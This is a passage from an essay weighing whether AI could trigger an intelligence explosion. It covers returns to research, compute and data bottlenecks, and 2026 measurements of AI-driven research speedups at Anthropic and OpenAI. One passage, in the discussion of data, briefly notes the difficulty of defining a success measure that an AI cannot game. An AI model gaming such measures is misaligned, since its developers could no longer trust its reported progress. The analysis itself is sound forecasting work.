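Hutter largely agrees with Chalmers but doubts that greater speed amounts to greater intelligence. He imagines a virtual world of intelligent programs that runs on increasingly fast computers. If the programs and their surroundings speed up together, the programs notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People watching from outside see activity that soon becomes too fast to follow. A speed explosion could therefore occur without anyone, inside or outside, observing an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replies that a real speedup would be less uniform, so the programs could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up.

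Intelligence may also have an upper bound. No one can play noughts and crosses better than a player who never loses, even with a faster brain. Hutter and a colleague proposed measuring general intelligence as average success at reaching goals across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Scores run from 0 to 1. The theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it.

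An intelligence score with an upper limit can be rescaled so that it grows without limit. If I is a score with a maximum of 1, 1/(1 − I) turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000. In Hutter's example, a chess program approaches perfect play at a steady rate, and its rescaled intelligence becomes infinite at a definite time, though its play hardly changes near the end. Conversely, Walsh notes that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A curve that goes to infinity is therefore not evidence of an intelligence explosion without an explanation of what a machine further along it can do.

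Hutter doubts that people are already close to the upper bound of intelligence, but cannot rule it out. Walsh questions whether human-level intelligence is a special threshold. People may not be intelligent enough to design a machine that can start an intelligence explosion, and a more intelligent machine may not be either.

### Are algorithms near their limits?

Thorstad suggests that software may have little room left to improve, because computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time. Walsh argues from *computational complexity*, the study of how much computation problems require. If a puzzle with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling a computer's speed lets it handle just one more variable. Some problems are harder still, and no computer, however fast, can solve undecidable problems.

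In October 2026, AI systems overturned one of the field's main assumptions about such limits. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October that their models had proved the hypothesis false. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). The divisor, √log n, grows without limit but very slowly, from about 3.7 for a million variables to about 5.3 for a trillion.

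There is no practical gain. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input that large. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discussed the refutation together with other recent AI results on two standard problems, 3SUM and APSP. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

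These discoveries weaken the claim that algorithms are near their limits. Part of the support for that claim came from many proven results of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can solve this problem faster than the ones we have". Szeider did not judge the proof, but notes that if it holds, the condition in all those results is false. OpenAI reports that a computer has verified the proof, and Szeider found that the verified statement contradicts the hypothesis. Experts were wrong about a limit in the field that studies limits most carefully, so a general impression that search algorithms or neural networks are close to their best deserves less trust.

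They do not show that much faster algorithms exist for anything AI developers need. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers, and a better method for astronomically large 3-SAT puzzles would not speed that up. Walsh's undecidable problems remain unsolvable, and perfect play at chess on boards of any size still provably takes exponential time. But Walsh concedes that these results are largely about worst cases, and that AI mostly uses rules of thumb that work in practice. A superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people, who can't solve the worst cases either.

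Other recent work may confirm a limit on approximation. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving on known approximate methods is as hard as finding the exact answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported on 7 October that three computer scientists had rushed to publish a milestone result of their own because of rumours of an AI proof. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, then announced a talk by Dana Moshkovitz under the heading "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)". If the proof holds, these limits will apply to AI systems too, unless P equals NP.

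The 3-SAT result is also evidence about design ability. An AI system found an algorithm that people had missed for 27 years, which is the kind of work an intelligence explosion would need. However, the problem was precisely stated, a computer could check the answer, and the new algorithm did not improve the system that found it.

### A limited burst

Most of Thorstad's objections apply to growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Defenders of the hypothesis can therefore argue that a short burst is enough. If the target is a thousandfold increase, ten doublings would reach it. Chip density doubled more than twenty times while the productivity of chip research was falling, but this took over forty years, and nobody has shown that intelligence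 can grow in the same way.

Chalmers argues that greater speed and numbers could take AI most of the way from human level to superintelligence, even if its algorithms were already close to their best. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, though perhaps not as far as people are above mice. This version of the argument depends heavily on hardware. Fitting five years of work into one second requires a speedup of about 158 million times, or 27 doublings for an AI that starts at human speed. This is possible only if the project involves no experiments or construction.

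A much smaller speedup could still matter. If bottlenecks limit research to ten times its present speed, a decade of progress would take a year. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would then face major new problems far faster than institutions can usually handle them, with little time for trial and error. Walsh thought in 2016 that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away, and doubted only that its intelligence would grow exponentially.

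The limited version is easier to believe because it claims less. A tenfold acceleration would be a historic break for governments and companies, but it would not by itself produce machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. It also needs a source of growth, which more chips could provide only as fast as factories and budgets allow. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the algorithms kept improving.

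## Whether AI could improve itself without more hardware

Most recent arguments for an intelligence explosion concern the case Hutter found implausible, in which AI keeps improving while the supply of chips stays the same. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development: writing better AI software, designing better chips, or producing more chips. *Software* here means everything other than compute that makes AI better, including training methods, data and ways of getting more out of a trained model. The software route is the quickest, because a developer can start using a better training method straight away, while a new chip design has to be manufactured first.

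This version of the argument assumes a lot of hardware at the start, though it doesn't require Moore's law to continue. Self-improvement begins when AI can do the work of AI researchers, and some company must own enough chips to train that AI and run many copies of it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, suppose that training takes 10²⁸ FLOP, about twenty times the estimate for Grok 4. If each AI researcher then needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, a company running them on 10²¹ FLOP/s would have the equivalent of a million people. Developers may therefore still need growth in compute to reach the starting point, and the dispute is about what happens if that growth then stops.

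### The threshold for acceleration

The strength of the feedback depends on the *returns to research*, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) doubles. Doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so the effort per month also doubles. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

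1. Efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last.
3. The AIs supply that effort twice as fast as they did during the last doubling.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
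|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would take only 3.4 years, so efficiency would in theory become infinite within that time. When r is below 1, progress slows even though the AIs keep getting better at research. The same condition applies in the speed explosion, where the doublings take a finite total time as long as each requires less than twice the work of the one before.

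The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, they partly duplicate one another's work and share the computers they use for experiments. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying the exponent by a number p, so that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Their middle guess for p is 0.3, which means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. Progress still speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, but much more gradually. Ten doublings then take 6.5 years when r is 2, and about 30 years when r is 0.5.

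### Where the estimates of r come from

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) made r central to this debate. They estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency has grown in a field with how fast its research inputs have grown. For example, if the compute needed for a task halves every nine months while the number of researchers doubles every eighteen, r is 2. Their estimates range from 1 to 4, above the threshold, and they conclude that a software intelligence explosion is plausible.

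*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects this and other estimates. The lowest, for computer chess, comes from a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives two more, for image recognition and language models.

| Estimate | Field | Middle value of r | Range |
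|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | several | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | image recognition, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several | – | 1–4 |

Most of the middle values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Houlden consider the figures for image recognition the best available and start from a value of 1.4, which they adjust for a world where AIs do the research and the hardware is fixed.

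| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main stage of training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for methods that suit ever larger computers | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

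The result depends heavily on these judgments. Without the first adjustment, which doubles r, the same calculation gives about 0.6, well below the threshold. The doubling is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress will at first accelerate at about 60%. They get this figure by spreading their uncertainty evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from a third of their estimate of 1.2 to three times it (0.4 to 3.6).

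Ho and Whitfill think all such estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models. They find suggestive but very uncertain evidence that r is above 1, and recommend targeted experiments. One problem with the historical data is that researchers had more compute almost every year, so nobody has observed a large field trying to improve its software with a fixed amount of compute.

### How fast and how far it might go

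Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect it to make software improve only about eight times as fast, because of duplicated work and a shortage of experiments. Their sources gave somewhat higher figures. Five AI researchers, asked directly about the total speedup, gave answers equivalent to about a tenfold gain, and a simple economic model gives fifteenfold. Davidson and Houlden chose the lower figure partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easy improvements.

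In 57% of the simulations, AI makes at least three years' worth of progress at recent rates within one year, and in 18% it makes at least ten years' worth. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Davidson and Houlden treat the model as a rough calculation and ask readers to trust its results to at most one significant figure.

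With the middle values of their inputs, the speed comes from the initial eightfold increase in the pace of progress rather than from later acceleration. They estimate that the efficiency of software has recently doubled about every three months, so at eight times that pace the first doubling takes about 11 days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the doublings get only slightly shorter, reaching about ten days by the ninth. They then lengthen, because the model lowers r as software approaches its limits, and the 24th takes more than three weeks. The 24 doublings, equivalent to three years of recent AI progress, take ten months in all, compared with nine months at a constant eight times the recent pace.

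In the middle case, most of the gain comes from the initial jump when AI takes over research, and the feedback only helps to maintain it for a while. Progress that year would still be dramatic, but far short of Bostrom's curve, which goes to infinity in 18 months. The more extreme outcomes require a higher r and a distant limit to what software can do.

Nobody knows where that limit is. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software that first automates AI research, based partly on comparisons with the human brain. Like Cotra, they put a lifetime of human learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what they suppose the first automated researcher will need for training. They then argue that the brain itself learns far from perfectly. One of their arguments uses Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. By that ratio, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses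 would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data, but a person who takes in one piece a second gets only about a billion by the age of thirty.

James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that estimate, according to *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Forethought's summary of a podcast discussion with Davidson. The reasoning behind it implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. The formula describes one kind of artificial network, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for brains. The software argument needs no further growth in hardware, but its estimate of how far the explosion could go still depends on the brain estimate from the hardware argument.

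### Experiments need chips

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute for experiments. Thorstad's general objection about bottlenecks therefore applies to a software intelligence explosion. How much it matters depends on how far better thinking can make up for limited compute, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

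The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. A company would then use four times as much compute per researcher if the elasticity is 2, and twice as much if it is 1. If the elasticity is zero, the company would keep the same mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute. The two inputs are *substitutes* when the elasticity is above 1, which means enough thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. When it is below 1, they are *complements*, and extra thinking eventually stops helping.

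If they are complements, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers can raise the pace of research only up to a ceiling. With equal weight on the two inputs and an elasticity of σ, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the present pace:

| Elasticity | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.61 | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works out the last of these cases and finds that research could speed up by a factor of at most about thirty. A company that reached this ceiling would get through a decade of research at today's pace in four months. With an elasticity of 0.5, any such speedup would be barely noticeable. The argument that compute will prevent an explosion therefore holds only if the elasticity is well below 1.

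Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it using figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff.

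Whitfill and Wu got opposite results depending on how they measured compute. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this value is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers are of no use without a matching number of large experiments.

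Both answers come from the same history, in which the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to an employee's time. If research depends on the number of FLOP, the companies were buying more of what had become cheaper, as one would expect if compute could replace staff. But the largest models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of one experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. If research depends on experiments at that scale, the companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that had become more expensive relative to staff, as one would expect if staff could not easily replace it.

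The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they applied one ratio to every company and year, based on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Using a fixed ratio weakens the second result in particular, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They also estimated many of the wages and could not separate researchers from other staff.

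In theory, if the inputs are substitutes, an explosion is possible whenever the returns to research are high enough. If they are complements, it can happen only if new ideas become easier to find as software improves. But then a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity at 1, between the two estimates, so in their model a shortage of experiments can slow progress but not cap it.

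Better software would not remove the shortage of large experiments. If a new method made training twice as efficient, a company could train a larger model on the same chips, but full-scale experiments would grow with the model, so it could run no more of them than before. To get more useful experiments from the same chips, the company would have to learn to predict large results from smaller tests. If tests a thousandth of the size were just as informative, it could run a thousand times as many.

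### Capability and efficiency

The models so far treat research labour as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is wrong for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as a range of tasks and separates progress in *capability*, the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

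An explosion needs both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the tasks that AI can't, which limits the pace of research. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited amount of AI labour raises research output only about sixfold. If it can do nine tenths of them, the limit is about 370-fold, because people can concentrate on the remaining tenth. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers it can supply never grows.

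Each kind of progress has its own return to research, with the same threshold of 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines several measurements to estimate growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two growth rates, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using METR's records of how long people take on its test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it previously could not. After removing the progress that came from extra training compute, he estimates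 a return on capability of 3.45, well above the threshold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, choosing each input at random from a range that covers the published evidence:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges he chose, so he warns against treating it as the probability of an explosion. The more useful result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, but in 85% of the fifth where it grows fastest. The central estimate is so close to the threshold that lowering the return on efficiency by 6% would prevent an explosion.

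The model leaves out experiments, since it counts only the compute that companies use to run AI researchers. When Tadepalli includes experimental compute in the growth rate of research inputs, the central estimate of the return on efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.80, below the threshold. The model also assumes that people always do some of the research, and it treats AI with better judgment than the best human researchers only as a gain in efficiency. If AI takes over the research completely, or becomes much better than people at choosing what to study, progress could be faster than the model allows.

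### Weak now or weak forever

Naam (2026), in *Where's the Intelligence Explosion?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Tadepalli's central estimate is that it is just strong enough. Both could be right if the shortfall shrinks as AI takes over more of the research.

Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 describes the loop in the long run, when AI does nearly all the research. While people still do most of it, making AI more efficient adds little to the total research labour. If AI supplies a tenth of that labour, doubling its efficiency raises the total by only 10%. In the early stage of Tadepalli's model, the strength of the loop is roughly the return on efficiency multiplied by AI's share of the labour, which is 0.21 for a share of one fifth and 0.11 for a share of one tenth. To sustain itself at that stage, the loop would have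 to be about five times as strong in the first case and nine times as strong in the second.

A loop that falls short by Naam's margin today could therefore become self-sustaining because AI does a larger share of the work, even if the underlying returns don't change. The sceptical conclusion holds only if the shortfall persists after that. A persistent shortfall would imply a long-run return of only 0.1 to 0.2, far below Tadepalli's range of 0.45 to 2.52. The lowest of the four measurements behind his efficiency figure would give a similar value.

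### Methods that pay off only at scale

Tadepalli's four measurements of efficiency growth imply very different returns when each is divided by the same growth in research staff:

| What the measurement covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running language models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
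| Compute to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Changes that save more at larger scale, such as the switch to transformers, account for a factor of 2,700 in the 6,930-fold efficiency gain they could explain between 2012 and 2023. Everything else improved efficiency only 2.6-fold. Tadepalli gives this measurement a sixth of the weight in his average. If he left it out and kept the relative weights of the others, the return would rise to about 1.26.

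This is the strongest reason to doubt that software can improve quickly without more hardware, because it suggests that much of the recorded software progress depended on growing hardware. Davidson and Houlden address the same problem by cutting r from 3 to 1.7, a reduction of less than half. They base this on two measurements for image recognition, one of which holds the target fixed. The last row would justify a reduction of about nine tenths.

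Software discoveries can still produce large gains on a fixed stock of hardware. The transformer was one such discovery, and a company that had the computers of 2023 but still used older networks would have gained its full benefit as soon as it switched. But researchers would no longer get steadily bigger computers, which make old methods more valuable and new ones worth trying. The true return with fixed hardware probably lies between the last row and the others, so the threshold remains within the range of uncertainty.

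Dependence on scale also makes the shortage of experiments worse. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could run many small tests but few large ones. Tillman and Davidson give two examples of this problem, the transformer and the *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Both outperform alternatives only at large scale, so researchers who judged them by small tests might have discarded them. Khatri and colleagues found similar reversals between small and large runs in their reinforcement-learning experiments. AIs might learn to predict such reversals by measuring how a method's advantage changes across several small scales. But they would need some large runs to check those predictions, and each would use chips that could otherwise run automated researchers.

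### Running out of data

AI systems also need data to learn from. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Davidson considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every kind of job, which might take years or decades to collect. He looked for a data bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating and did not find a convincing one, though he expects a shortage of data to slow the explosion.

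This optimism rests partly on how few examples people need to learn. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that machines will probably need new methods to learn as much from as little data. Davidson and other optimists think researchers will find them quickly, since human learning proves that it can be done. But this doesn't show how long the search will take, which was also the weakness of Chalmers's argument from evolution. Another way around the shortage of data is to let AI practise in simulated environments, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. This works well for games with exact rules, but less well for work that nobody can simulate accurately.

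AI that does AI research may also be able to collect better data for itself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel returns to the finding that data explains more of the recent progress in pretraining than new network designs do. Public text collections improved mainly through better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers did that work without being experts in the subjects the text covered, so AI that can replace those researchers could presumably do it too. The work would take compute, however, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that generating good data might use a lot of chips in future, which their model does not take into account.

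*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions the common view that AI good enough to automate AI research will soon become superintelligent in every field. AI companies have concentrated on coding and AI research, where a computer can often check the result. Patel agrees that current abilities are uneven, noting that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he argues that better learning methods carry over to other fields. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and now use them in many other fields.

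These examples show that a method can carry over to new fields, but developers still had to find data or rewards to train on in each one. One critic told Patel that the hard part is defining a measure of success that an AI can't game. Patel suggests some general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI could improve on both inside a data centre. Whether it could then run a company or treat patients would depend on how much it still had to learn by doing the work, and it could learn that only as fast as the work happens.

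## What measurements and forecasts say about rapid takeoff

The published estimates of r come from years in which people did nearly all the research. In 2026, AI companies began releasing figures on how much research their systems do, and outside testers began checking whether progress had sped up.

### Anthropic's faster year

The most detailed check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, whose task-length data Tadepalli used, had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, hiring and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the latest year as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026),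 METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Each AI system has a capability C, each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

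Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The index can keep rising after the newest systems get everything right on the easier tests, because their scores on harder tests can still improve. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025). As with a chess rating, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points a year, which need not make the models twice as useful.

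The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other analyses of the tests give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

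METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that the removed information included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Some of that evidence had made METR confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

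Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the data points for public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, with the same pace before and after. With unreleased internal models included, the points fit a steeper line instead.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

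### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more than twofold:

1. If AI improves only the methods, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. This matches a world in which methods normally supply between half and two thirds of the growth.
2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If research output is proportional to √(labour × compute) and compute does not change, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup. For a speedup of 2 to 3, that is 4 to 9 times.
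3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough figure for the present is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speedup, which is surprisingly close. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging their effect.

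Cotra's second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers and compute, a quantity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine. An elasticity of 0.5 would limit the speedup to twofold. If methods at Anthropic really are improving 2.5 times as fast on the same experimental compute, the elasticity must be above about 0.57, and the most pessimistic estimates of the compute bottleneck are wrong. Alternatively, part of the speedup may have come from giving researchers a lot more compute.

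Other estimates of the researchers' speedup are lower. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from several economic models that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree.

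METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids most of these assumptions. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two models that METR randomly assigned to them. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This figure compares the two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It also comes from a single task with an easily measured outcome.

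### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined the tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% without help in March and an estimated 46% in October.

AI agents' success rates vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. Since the slowest parts of a process limit the whole, the weak areas may matter more than the average.

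An earlier release, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reports that until June the company's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute supply had also grown significantly.

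These success rates cover the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. As agents improve, people give them harder work, so a rising success rate may understate progress. On the other hand, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success for the September figures and left out cases with unclear outcomes.

### Long tasks and messy tasks

The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, is still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from the November 2026 update that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold under METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months. At the current rate, AI would be able to complete tasks of a working year, or 2,000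 hours, in the middle of 2028, after another 5.6 doublings.

Earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the previous update, had also found tenfold growth. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizable share of their compute on reinforcement learning and could no longer raise that share quickly. By November the trend showed no slowdown.

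In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that measurement is becoming harder. Few people will spend weeks on a test task, so METR has to estimate how long the longest ones would take. Another difficulty is that most tasks have answers a computer can check, so METR added some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

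*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these trends with the companies' internal data, using the longest task an agent can do with a success rate of at least 80%. The task lengths estimated from METR's chart and the capability index are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's.

The gap is real, but the 80% standard probably exaggerates it. If more than a fifth of researchers' requests are impossible or too vague, no system could reach 80% on them. At a 50% standard, OpenAI's agents manage tasks of perhaps two or three hours. METR's figure of a working week is still about fifteen times longer, if it uses the same standard. Well-specified tests evidently overstate what AI can do in ordinary research, but that alone doesn't show that AI will improve more slowly at ordinary research.

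Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on its capability index at the end of 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Could spending explain it?

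One would expect progress to be twice as fast early in an intelligence explosion, but also if the companies were spending much more.

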